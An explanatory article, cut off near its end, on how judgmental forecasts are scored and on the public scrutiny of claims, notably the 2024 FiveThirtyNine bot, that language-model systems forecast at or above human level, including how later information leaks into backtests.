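# Claims of superhuman AI forecasting and their public scrutiny

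## How forecasts are made and scored

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event by weighing evidence and argument, whereas statistical forecasting fits a model to a long run of data. Judgmental forecasting suits events with little historical data, such as a court ruling, a ceasefire, or the first flight of a new rocket. Until recently, only people did it well. Since 2024, several groups have claimed that systems built on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, forecast as well as the best humans or better. The Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, made the best-known early claim in September 2024 for a bot named FiveThirtyNine, and outsiders disputed it within days. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute made a more cautious claim about results on its own benchmark in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters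 on ForecastBench*. Judging either claim requires some knowledge of how forecasts are made and scored.

### A question and its rules

A forecasting question asks about a future event and comes with written rules for deciding the answer. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a typical example from April 2023, when SpaceX was preparing its Starship rocket for a first full flight test: "Will Starship achieve liftoff before Monday, May 1st, 2023?" The question would resolve Yes if Starship left the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59 pm Eastern time on 30 April. It opened on 17 April, and forecasters could enter probabilities until it closed or resolved. Starship lifted off on 20 April and broke up about four minutes later. The question still resolved Yes because the rules did not require a successful flight.

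Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast such questions, compares a question's rules to a legal contract. It considers "When will the United States collapse?" a bad question because two careful readers could disagree about whether a collapse had happened. A good question would be what score the country will receive in a specific report for a specific year. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, and annuls it if events make one of its assumptions false. In both cases, the question doesn't count towards anyone's score.

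A mistake about a legal detail can change a forecast substantially. *Anthropic vs USG*, an essay of March 2026, forecasts whether the AI company Anthropic would be a designated "supply chain risk" on 1 May. The US government had made two designations under separate statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts, and the question would resolve No only if neither designation still stood. The first simulation wrongly assumed that either court could rule on both designations, and it gave a 14% chance of Yes. Correcting this mistake raised the forecast to 43%, close to the Metaculus crowd's 50%. The question resolved Yes.

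### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. Each forecast is a probability between 0 and 1, and each outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

| Outcome | Cautious forecast | Squared error | Bold forecast | Squared error |
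|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happens (1) | 70% | (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 | 95% | (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 |
| Does not happen (0) | 30% | (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 | 5% | (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 |
| Does not happen (0) | 60% | (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36 | 95% | (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.18** | | **0.3025** |

The bold forecaster came closer on two of the three questions but still finished well behind. One confident miss made the total score worse than forecasting 50% on every question would have.

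Besides punishing such misses, squaring encourages forecasters to report what they believe. Suppose the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster states f. The expected score is then p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which rearranges to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when f equals p, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards the probability placed on whatever happened. Someone asked whether a fair die will show a six should answer about 17%, but under that rule an answer of 5% earns more on average (0.80 against 0.72).

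The second term, p(1 − p), is the error that no forecaster with the same information could remove, and it depends only on the question. It is 0.0475 for an event with a true chance of 5% and 0.25 for a toss-up. So a forecaster who says 15% when the true chance is 5% has an expected score of 0.0575, more than four times better than the 0.25 expected for a more accurate forecaster who says 50% about a toss-up.

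Comparing Brier scores from different sets of questions can be misleading. The human crowd that Halawi and colleagues used for comparison scored 0.104 on questions from Metaculus and 0.200 on questions from Manifold, a prediction market. Their AI system scored 0.134 and 0.219. Comparing the system's Metaculus score with the crowd's Manifold score would make the system look far better than people, although the crowd beat it on both sites. The two crowds were made up of different people, which could explain some of the difference between their scores. But the same system also scored worse on Manifold, so harder questions probably explain most of the difference.

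Comparing forecasters on identical questions corrects for the uncertainty inherent in each question. A forecaster's expected Brier score on a question includes the term p(1 − p), where p is the true chance of the event. This term cancels when one forecaster's expected score is subtracted from another's, so the difference depends only on how far each forecast was from p.

Metaculus scores forecasts with logarithms instead of squares. Its log score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Full confidence in the right answer scores 0, and full confidence in the wrong one scores minus infinity (the site limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9% to avoid this). The log score penalizes overconfidence heavily. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not. In the second case, the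 same change worsens the Brier score by less than 0.02.

For two forecasters, A and B, the head-to-head score is 100 × ln(A's probability ÷ B's probability), again using the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero means they did equally well, and a positive score means A did better. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* gives the example of a question about whether China's youth unemployment rate for August 2024 would exceed 18.0%. A group of professional forecasters put the chance at 6%, and a group of bots put it at 62%. The rate did exceed 18.0%, so the bots' score against the professionals was 100 × ln(0.62 ÷ 0.06), or about +234. Had the answer been No, the formula would have used the probabilities of No, which were 38% for the bots and 94% for the professionals, and the bots would have scored about −91.

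Averages over a whole contest are much smaller. An average of −20 means that A typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that B gave it. A single question can still matter a good deal. Over a hundred questions, the Chinese unemployment result alone would raise the bots' average by 2.3 points.

### Calibration is not accuracy

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, events given 20% happen about 20% of the time, and so on. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Suppose that half of a hundred events happen. A forecaster who gives every event 50% is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, but these forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Another forecaster gives 90% to fifty of the events, of which 45 happen, and 10% to the other fifty, of which 5 happen. This forecaster is just as well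 calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.09, because the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones.

The system that Halawi and colleagues built was roughly as well calibrated as the crowd but less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.179 against 0.149 over all questions. It tended to hedge, seldom giving probabilities as low as the crowd's when the crowd was nearly sure that something would not happen. Its forecasts also improved less than the crowd's as evidence accumulated late in a question's life. Developers can often repair poor calibration afterwards with a formula such as Platt scaling, which pushes probabilities towards or away from the extremes. Halawi and colleagues tried other standard corrections and got no improvement. Their system's weakness was in discriminating between cases, which rescaling its probabilities could not fix.

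### Crowds and experts

The human side of that comparison was a crowd forecast, which combines many people's probabilities. Metaculus calls its crowd forecast the Community Prediction and calculates it as a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It is hard to beat; according to Metaculus, it has ranked in the top ten of the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016.

The median of a group's forecasts can score better than most of the group's members, or even all of them. For example, three forecasters might each predict three events, all of which happen. On each event, one forecaster says 50%, another 70% and another 90%, and they rotate so that each gives each number once. Every forecaster's average Brier score is (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01) ÷ 3, or about 0.117, where lower is better. The median is 70% every time and scores 0.09. The forecaster who says 90% beats the median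 on each event, but that is a different person each time, and the median beats all three over the full set.

The benefit of taking a median depends on forecasters making different mistakes. If they had all read the same wrong article, they would err in the same direction, and so would the median. It also helps if the weaker forecasters are not too weak. Halawi and colleagues cite a Metaculus analysis in which a combination of all the site's forecasters consistently beat combinations of only the best 5, 10 or 30. With bots, however, larger teams have done worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the latest Metaculus contest between bots and professionals, a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 head-to-head points behind the humans, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 behind. Metaculus had seen the same decline in its spring contest and attributed it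 to less skilled bots joining the team. Shared mistakes may also contribute, since many bots run on the same few models.

Two distinct groups of proven forecasters also serve as human opponents for AI. Superforecasters are people certified for top accuracy by the company Good Judgment or identified by its earlier research project, which is associated with the political scientist Philip Tetlock. Metaculus selects and pays Pro forecasters based on their record on its site and a history of explaining their reasoning clearly.

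### What a language-model forecaster does

A language model's training data ends at a date called its knowledge cutoff, so the model alone has no information about later events. Developers therefore add a scaffold, a program that finds news, runs the model several times and combines the results. The 2024 system by Halawi and colleagues is an old example, but its parts are easy to see.

1. The model reads the question and writes search queries. Some come from breaking the question into smaller ones, so that for an election it looks up campaign finances and economic indicators as well as polls. News services return articles.
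2. A cheaper model rates each article's relevance from the title and the first 250 words, and the program discards the weak ones. The cheaper model then summarises the rest, and the 15 most relevant summaries go forward.
3. The forecasting model restates the question, argues for Yes and for No, weighs the arguments and settles on a first probability. It then checks that number for over- or underconfidence and against base rates, meaning how often such things have happened before.
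4. The program repeats the exercise to get six forecasts. Three come from GPT-4 with different instructions, and three from a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had trained further on examples of reasoning that beat the crowd.
5. A trimmed mean, an average that limits the pull of extreme values, turns the six into one.

The researchers also tested the system with parts removed. Without the extra training, its Brier score worsened from 0.179 to 0.186. Without the extra training or the news, it worsened to 0.206, barely better than the 0.208 of the best model given only the question. Most of the gain over a model given only the question therefore came from looking up news.

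Bots in 2026 have the same basic design as earlier ones but use much stronger models. Metaculus runs standard bots for comparison, which search the news, put the results into a prompt of about 30 lines, forecast five times and submit a combination of the five forecasts. Before answering, the model must write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, and one scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that "the world changes slowly most of the time". In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), the model must come up with the answer itself, in a few words, and give the probability that it is right. The prompt includes the scoring rule.

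Other developers build much more complex bots. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 bot tournament, runs several research processes in parallel and takes screenshots of the web pages that will be used to settle the question. For a long time, the added complexity helped little. The best of Metaculus's simple bots came 2nd out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025. By spring 2026 the best ranked 18th out of 173, which suggests that the added complexity has begun to help.

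### Backtests and live tests

A backtest runs a system on questions whose answers are already known, while trying to limit it to information available at the time. Halawi and colleagues used 914 questions that appeared in June 2023 or later, after their models' knowledge cutoff. For each question, they picked up to five simulated forecast dates and let the search return only articles published by each date. Developers can score hundreds of questions at once, change the scaffold and rerun them all the same day. But a valid backtest depends on keeping out later information, and any way it gets in is called leakage.

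In a live test, the system answers before anyone knows the outcome, so the answer can't leak. During the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus released questions to the bots one at a time, gave them 90 minutes for each, and hid the professionals' forecasts so that no bot could copy them. Questions could be scored only once their outcomes were known, so collecting 297 scored questions took from January to May. The professionals had answered only 99 of these.

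Forecasts about more distant events take longer to score. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a live benchmark that releases new questions every two weeks and asks for some forecasts up to ten years ahead. The last answers to its first set of questions are due in 2034.

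## The FiveThirtyNine claim of September 2024 and the response to it

The dispute over FiveThirtyNine began with a podcast interview that the economist Tyler Cowen recorded on 22 July 2024 with Nate Silver, the election forecaster who founded the website FiveThirtyEight. According to the transcript, Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players* (2024), Cowen asked when an AI could take over Silver's job. Silver thought election forecasting might take longer to automate than most work, because the data are sparse and the forecaster often has to make judgment calls. Cowen then set a lower standard and asked when an AI would be as good as one of Tetlock's superforecasters. Cowen guessed three or four years, perhaps only two, while Silver guessed "15 or 20".

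Seven weeks later, on 8 September, the Center for AI Safety replied that AI had already reached the level Cowen had asked Silver about. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng et al., 2024) quoted Silver's number and announced a bot called FiveThirtyNine, a play on the name of Silver's website, FiveThirtyEight. The paper described the question to Silver as one about "superhuman forecasting abilities", although Cowen had asked only about matching a superforecaster. This error did not help the paper's case, since a bot as good as claimed would also have met Cowen's lower standard. But it put the word "superhuman" at the front of the announcement, and much of the later argument was about that word.

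### How the bot worked

FiveThirtyNine combined a news search with carefully written instructions for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. The instructions told GPT-4o to act as an AI that is superhuman at forecasting. When a user typed in a question, the model wrote search queries, and the program fetched news and opinion articles. GPT-4o summarized the articles as a list of key facts, gave reasons for and against the event, and weighed each reason by its strength. It then chose a tentative probability, allowing for the news's tendency to focus on negative and sensational events. Finally, it checked that number and adjusted it if necessary. In the announcement's worked example, the bot gave Donald Trump a 52% chance of winning the 2024 election.

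The bot did all this in seconds. Anyone could use it for free on a public web page, which also showed the prompt. Its design was much simpler than the one Halawi and colleagues had published earlier that year. Phan and colleagues had given the model no extra training, and they thought that such training could make the bot far more accurate.

### The test on 177 questions

The evidence for the bot was a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions. The team believed that GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, and they limited the search to articles published before a certain date. One question asked whether Israel would attack Iran before 1 May 2024, and the team graded it as a No.

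The crowd's accuracy on the 177 questions was 87.0%, and the bot's was 87.7%, give or take 1.4 points. The announcement did not define accuracy, and a reader on the web forum LessWrong asked what it meant. Usually it means the share of questions on which the forecast falls on the right side of 50%, and the crowd's figure fits that reading, since 154 out of 177 is 87.0%. This is a crude measure because a forecast of 51% earns as much credit as one of 99%. Another reader guessed that accuracy meant the average probability given to the actual outcome, which would be a worse measure because it rewards exaggeration, as in Metaculus's example of the die. On either reading, the bot's lead was half the stated margin of error, and on the usual reading it was about one question.

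The announcement gave only the accuracy figures. *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, a separate four-page technical report, reported the Brier scores. The crowd scored 0.0952 and the bot 0.0999, so the bot was slightly behind. After the team adjusted the bot's probabilities with Platt scaling, its score improved to 0.0934, slightly ahead of the crowd.

### From crowd level to superhuman

The bot does not clearly beat the crowd on any of these numbers, but the case for calling it superhuman did not depend on that. Phan and colleagues argued that the bot did roughly as well as crowds of experienced forecasters, and "since crowds are for the most part superhuman, so is FiveThirtyNine". A crowd's combined forecast beats nearly everyone in it, so a bot that matched the crowd would too. The reasoning holds if the bot did match the crowd, but it uses "superhuman" in an unusual sense. Most readers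 would take the word to mean better than humans can do, and a Metaculus crowd's forecast is a combination of human forecasts.

The team seem to have known that the word "superhuman" would cause trouble. In *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the LessWrong version of the announcement, they called FiveThirtyNine "an AI forecasting bot", whereas on the center's own site they called it "a superhuman AI forecasting bot". The LessWrong version also has a softer key sentence, which describes crowds as superhuman and the bot as superhuman "in a similar sense". A note then points readers to the limitations further down.

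Phan and colleagues acknowledged several limitations in a paragraph that is the same in both versions. The bot would answer questions that made no sense, and its probabilities were not always consistent with one another. It did poorly on recent and imminent events because it assumed by default that Joe Biden was still running for president. They also explained that by superhuman they meant "around crowd level in accuracy", not superior in every respect. They compared this to academics calling image classifiers superhuman on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, even though specially altered photographs can fool them.

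The claim mostly spread without these qualifications. The Twitter announcement described an AI that could "predict the future at a superhuman level", and the thread had more than half a million views within two days. The technology site The Decoder, in *CAIS claims their AI forecaster "FiveThirtyNine" beats human experts*, reported that the bot had "surpassed the experts" with its 87.7%, although it listed several of the limitations. It also quoted Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, as predicting that AI forecasters "will soon automate most prediction markets".

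### Halawi's rerun

Most of the early criticism under the LessWrong announcement was about leakage. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, doubted that the date limit on the search had kept later news out. His first trial search, limited to pages from before October 2023, returned an article about Israel and Iran with updates from April 2024. He later softened this criticism after reading the bot's code and finding that it did check when a page was last updated. But he thought that check was unreliable, and offered to bet that the bot would do worse on live questions than the center had advertised.

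Danny Halawi, first author of the earlier forecasting paper and by then at Anthropic, reran the bot on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023, using the center's own models, prompts and search code. The bot's Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141 (lower is better).

| Test | Questions | Bot's Brier score | Crowd's Brier score | Bot against crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, raw forecasts | 177 | 0.0999 | 0.0952 | 0.0047 worse |
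| Center for AI Safety, after Platt scaling | 177 | 0.0934 | 0.0952 | 0.0018 better |
| Halawi's rerun | 324 | 0.195 | 0.141 | 0.054 worse |

Halawi also disputed the October 2023 cutoff. GPT-4o had information about Mike Johnson replacing Kevin McCarthy as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, which happened at the end of that month and was the subject of a question in the Metaculus dataset. Scott Alexander recounted in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) that commenters on Manifold, especially the AI researcher Neel Nanda, had also questioned the underlying model, which seemed to have information about an earthquake in November 2023.

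Readers on LessWrong disagreed about the rerun. One thought the result was so bad that someone else should check it. Another did not think the bot's score of 0.195 was terrible, given that Manifold advertises its own score of 0.17 as very good. A third replied that only the comparison with the crowd on the same questions was meaningful, and that it was damning. The bot trailed the crowd by about as much as it would have beaten a forecaster who answered 50% to every question.

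The third reader was right about the comparison. Halawi's questions seem to have been harder than the center's, since the crowd's score was 0.046 worse on them. The bot's raw score was 0.095 worse, so difficulty might explain about half of its decline. Leakage in the first test could explain the rest, but so could a weakness that easy questions had hidden, and one rerun can't separate the two. Halawi also published the result in a Twitter thread rather than a paper, which left readers little to check it with. Still, the bot trailed the crowd by 0.054, more than ten times the raw gap in the center's own test. Even if the rerun overstated the problem considerably, the bot would not have matched the crowd on these questions.

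### FutureSearch's critique

On 12 September, nikos, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2024) criticised four papers from that year, including the center's, in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*. They were from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, and began by disclosing their stake in the question. If a few prompts around a language model could produce superhuman forecasts, they wrote, "this would obsolete a lot of our work".

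That is a good reason to check their arguments, and anyone could check most of their case against FiveThirtyNine. They cited Halawi's rerun and the signs of leakage. They also noted that the bot had beaten the crowd only after the team adjusted the bot's probabilities, and asked whether it would still have won if the human forecasts had been adjusted in the same way.

FutureSearch also proposed a stricter definition of "superhuman", under which an AI forecaster would have to consistently outperform the crowd on a large number of randomly selected questions from a good forecasting site. One reader called this unfairly demanding, arguing that the crowd is already superhuman. The company answered that a few keen and clever individuals do about as well as the crowd, so the standard should not be much lower. It added that the papers themselves had made the comparison with crowds.

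The two sides disagreed less about individual forecasters than about crowds. Phan and colleagues had claimed that their bot was better than experienced human forecasters and about as good as crowds of them. FutureSearch was fairly confident that some AI systems could already beat average or even experienced forecasters, but thought it very unlikely that any system yet built came close to the crowd or to the top 2% of forecasters on Metaculus. It based this view partly on its own tests, which it admitted were preliminary and not rigorous enough for a paper.

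In its original post, FutureSearch wrongly accused the center of comparing the bot with the average of five random users' forecasts instead of the Community Prediction. The technical report was ambiguous about this, since it mentioned sampling five forecasts for each question and averaging them. After a reader suggested that the five forecasts were the bot's own, FutureSearch agreed and withdrew the accusation the same day.

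### Odd answers

Anyone could try FiveThirtyNine, and the many people who did soon found obvious errors. One LessWrong reader asked for the chance that Iran would possess a nuclear weapon before 2030, 2040 and 2050, and got 35%, 30% and 30%. The probability can't be lower with a later deadline, because anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2040. Another reader got a 15% chance that two Californian teams would make the 2025 NBA finals. The true chance was zero, because all of California's teams play in the same conference and each conference sends one team to the finals.

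Alexander's trials went no better. The bot gave a 35% chance that Próspera, a privately governed zone in Honduras, would have at least 1,000 inhabitants in 2027, which Alexander thought reasonable. It also gave a 35% chance of a population of 100,000 in 2028. It had retrieved many articles about Próspera's prospects but had not determined its population or growth rate.

Alexander also confirmed a stranger result that a Twitter user had found. In September 2024, the bot gave a 55% chance that Biden would still be president in October 2025, after discussing his age and mental fitness at length. Biden had dropped out of the race in July and would leave office in January 2025. The model's old training data didn't seem to explain the error, because when Alexander asked the same question about October 2029, the bot mentioned that Biden had dropped out in favor of Kamala Harris. Alexander guessed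 that the model had instead answered a more familiar question, whether Biden was too old to stay in office.

FiveThirtyNine also gave inconsistent answers to closely related questions. A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked whether Trump would win the presidential election and got 53%, then asked whether Harris would win and got 65%. Rephrasing the Harris question as a statement lowered the answer to 55%. On LessWrong, someone who asked roughly the same question about AI in several ways got answers from 10% to 78%.

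FiveThirtyNine also did badly on questions about the near future, as the center had warned it would. In mid-September, Manifold gave former president Jimmy Carter a 95% chance of reaching his hundredth birthday, then about two weeks away. FiveThirtyNine gave him 35%, even after a user had supplied the date and told it that Carter was alive. Carter turned 100 on 1 October.

These trials are weaker evidence than Halawi's rerun, because people were looking for failures and shared the funniest ones, and forecasting sites rarely ask about impossible events. The Brier score also penalizes mistakes like the one about basketball only lightly, with a penalty of 0.0225 for an answer of 15%. A bot could make many such mistakes and still score well on ordinary questions. The answers about Iran and Próspera are more serious because they suggest that the bot gave little weight to the date or the number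 in a question, and ordinary forecasting questions often depend on those details.

Some people were still impressed. In *AI #81*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (Zvi, 2024) thought the prompt made "a remarkably not-bad superforecaster" for at least some kinds of medium-term events. Alexander headed the item in *Mantic Monday* "Probably No Superintelligent Forecaster Yet", but praised the team for releasing the first high-quality AI forecaster that, as far as Alexander knew, the public could use for free. In 2026, Alexander returned to the subject in a post titled *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

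### The authors' replies and Metaculus's answer

The center did not withdraw the claim. Hendrycks defended the word "superhuman" in comments on Manifold and answered several critics there. The team replied that it had screened the articles for leakage more rigorously than commenters assumed. That may be true, but the technical report had mentioned only the search engine's date limit, so readers could not have known about any additional screening. The announcement on the center's website still has "superhuman" in its title and describes the bot that way in its second paragraph.

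Traders on Manifold doubted the center's claim. A market on whether anyone would find substantive issues with it before 2025 soon attracted a lot of trading, and the price strongly favored Yes. On LessWrong, some of the anger was about conduct. One commenter complained that Hendrycks had left the Twitter thread up after the first criticisms and feared that this would damage the reputation of AI safety researchers generally. Another thought it unreasonable to demand a change of mind within about a day, and argued that researchers should have time to investigate criticism properly and should then retract the claim if it turned out to be wrong.

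Metaculus, whose questions the center had used, proposed settling the matter in its live forecasting contest. In a comment under the LessWrong announcement, a staff member invited Hendrycks to enter a bot and offered to pay for the model. The contest had opened in July with $30,000 in prizes and more than 300 questions. The staff member doubted that a bot with a single prompt could compete, but said they would "love to be proven wrong".

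In late September, Metaculus published a fuller response that called the center's methodology "highly contested" and judged that Silver's scepticism was still warranted, because AI did not yet match experienced forecasters. This verdict was harsher than FutureSearch's two weeks earlier. The interim results from the contest were less clear-cut. On the questions they shared with the Pro forecasters, two bots were slightly ahead, though not by a statistically significant margin, and eight were significantly behind. Metaculus admitted that the bots had done better than it expected.

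More evidence against the claim soon followed. ForecastBench, which Halawi co-wrote, first appeared around the end of September. Karger and colleagues tested 17 leading models, including GPT-4o, and found that they forecast less accurately than superforecasters and, by a smaller margin, than the general public. In the Metaculus contest, which ended in early October, the team of the best bots finished an average of 11.3 head-to-head points behind the Pros (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 21.8), according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

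## How later information gets into tests on past questions

Leakage on just two questions could have produced FiveThirtyNine's lead over the crowd. After Platt scaling, the bot's average Brier score on 177 questions was 0.0018 lower, and so better, than the crowd's, a total difference of 0.32 points (0.0018 × 177). A 50% forecast always scores 0.25, while a nearly certain forecast that proves correct scores close to 0. If later information moved two forecasts from 50% to near-certainty in the right direction, it lowered the bot's total by about 0.50 points, more than its whole lead.

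Leaked information could have produced FiveThirtyNine's lead without giving away the answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) treats a leaky forecast as a weighted average of the outcome and the forecast made without the leak. If the outcome has weight w, the error shrinks to (1 − w) times its leak-free size and the Brier score to (1 − w)² times, a reduction of w(2 − w) of the leak-free score. A weight of 0.5 therefore brings 75% of the benefit of having the answer, and a weight of 0.3 brings 51%. In FiveThirtyNine's case, moving two forecasts from 50% to 75% would have reduced its total Brier score by 0.375 points, still more than its lead.

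This arithmetic doesn't prove that leakage produced the lead, but the lead counts as evidence only if the test kept out nearly all leakage, which is hard to do. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) collected the ways backtests fail, with examples from published systems. They argued that the scores are hard to trust while these flaws remain, though they had no proof that fixing them would lower any system's score.

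### Training data after the stated cutoff

Developers publish a knowledge cutoff to warn users that a model may lack later facts, but they don't promise that it lacks all of them. The date may apply only to the bulk of the training text, and the examples of good answers that developers collect afterwards to train the model can contain newer information. Some developers, such as Mistral, publish no cutoff date.

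Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o, the model FiveThirtyNine used, with a stated cutoff of October 2023. They asked when Biden had met the Chinese president Xi Jinping in 2023, and the model replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added an instruction giving the cutoff as November 2023, the model gave the correct date and place, 15 November in San Francisco. Officials had not announced these details until 8 November. The example isn't conclusive, because newspapers in October had discussed a November visit and the model could have guessed the most likely day.

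The standing instructions that a developer gives a model can also contain later facts. Anthropic's Claude chatbot had a cutoff of November 2024 at one point, but its instructions reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

The only strict limit on what a model can know is its release date, as long as nobody changes its instructions afterwards. Paleka and colleagues thought that leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff might be enough in practice. Either rule reduces the number of usable questions, which is already shrinking because developers now train models on more recent data and replace them sooner.

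### Searches limited by date

A model with no later training data can still find the answer by searching the web. Backtests usually try to prevent this by asking the search engine for pages published before the forecast date, but search engines often misdate pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to pages from January to September 2024. One result, dated 14 January, mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

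Many other pages have the right publication date but have changed since. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. One Metaculus question, opened in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. A date-limited search returned a missile database from 2017 whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text contained no later information, but the list of related stories beside it included one about a launch in December 2023. For a question about new NATO members, a page supposedly last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023.

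A later article can reveal the answer by what it omits. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of their conflicts from 1951 to 2025 that listed no war in the relevant period.

To measure how common such leaks are, El Lahib and colleagues took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and fetched about 100 pages for each from Google, with the date limit set to the day the question opened. They did the same with DuckDuckGo. A language model then rated how much later information each page contained, and about a third of the pages had some.

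| Share of questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| gave strong evidence about the outcome, or the answer itself | 71% | 81% |
| directly revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

The researchers then had a model forecast 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned a page revealing the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with pages that gave the answer or strong evidence for it.

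These results don't directly measure how much leaks inflate scores in a typical backtest. All 93 questions had a known leak, and a system that reads 15 articles per question, as Halawi and colleagues' did, will come across fewer leaks than one that reads 100. The same model was also both judge and forecaster, so it may have misread some pages the same way in both roles. Still, the audit shows that a date limit alone provides little protection.

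A search engine can leak information even if every page it returns is old and unchanged, because it ranks old pages using what later became important. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, and a prominent result explained how the Electoral College works. Few people would have connected the date with that subject before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic. These results would give a forecaster a hint about what would matter later. The researchers couldn't prove that later events had influenced the ranking. A filter that checks articles for later facts would not catch this kind of leak.

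Filters that discard articles obviously containing later information can also make a question easier than it really was. The Center for AI Safety's team used such a filter for FiveThirtyNine, according to Paleka and colleagues. Suppose an article originally pointed towards the wrong outcome and its publisher later corrected it. A forecaster at the time would have read the misleading version, but the filter removes the article altogether.

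*Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (Hsieh, Fu and Chen, 2024) made a similar claim and also relied on a date limit. It reported that a system that searched for news and ran numerical simulations could match or outperform human predictions. FutureSearch criticised the test over leakage. Hsieh and colleagues had collected Manifold's forecasts on 15 April 2024 for questions that would resolve within two weeks, then run their system at a later date that they did not specify. If they ran it in May or afterwards, every answer was already public, and only Google's date limit could keep the system from finding it. FutureSearch also found invented base rates in the paper's sample of the system's reasoning, which made it doubt that the system could outperform good human forecasters.

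### Questions that hint at their answers

Sometimes a question's presence in a backtest reveals its answer. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a backtest run in 2025 could include the question only if the answer was already No. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. It helps a system only if the system takes into account that it is being backtested and when the backtest is being run.

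They found the problem in several published datasets. Halawi and colleagues had selected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved so early only if the answer was Yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset had this flaw, as did at least 10% of those in PROPHET, a 2025 dataset by Zhengwei Tao and colleagues. The flaw matters little for Halawi and colleagues' conclusion. Even if it improved their system's score by 0.25 points on each affected question, it would have improved the average by less than 0.01, and the system still scored 0.03 worse than the crowd.

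Questions written after the event are more vulnerable, because the news mostly covers things that happened. *Are LLMs Prescient?*, a 2025 paper by Hui Dai, Ryan Teehan and Mengye Ren, generated questions automatically from news articles. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question suggests that the answer is Yes. Paleka and colleagues estimated that over 90% of the dataset was too specific in this way, although they admitted this was a subjective judgment.

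They also ran a more objective test, in which they trained a small language model from 2021 on some of the questions and answers, then had it answer later questions without any news. It got up to 80% right on questions with four options, where guessing would get 25%. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, where guessing would get 50%, a model trained in the same way got only 55% and 59%. The small model was probably not forecasting, so the high score suggests that the wording of the generated questions gave away many of the answers. Paleka and his fellow researcher Florian Tramèr had helped to generate questions from news articles for an earlier paper, and the team found shortcuts in those questions too.

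Question sets generated from news articles also omit questions that people could reasonably have asked. If a company closes in early 2025, few reporters will write about its revenue later that year, so a program that generates questions from the news is unlikely to produce one about it. A forecaster in 2024 might well have faced that question and got it badly wrong.

One remedy is to use only questions that could have been resolved by the time of the test, whatever the answer. This would exclude the questions about the Queen and Sudan. Paleka and colleagues found fewer obvious leaks in ForecastBench, a live benchmark.

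### Telling a model to ignore what it has learned

Most past questions resolved before the latest models' training cutoffs. To use them in tests, researchers can tell a model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, giving nine models about 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. About 200 resolved before the earliest model's cutoff, in April 2024, so the answers were probably in every model's training data. The rest resolved after the latest cutoff, in January 2025, so their answers should not have been in any model's training data.

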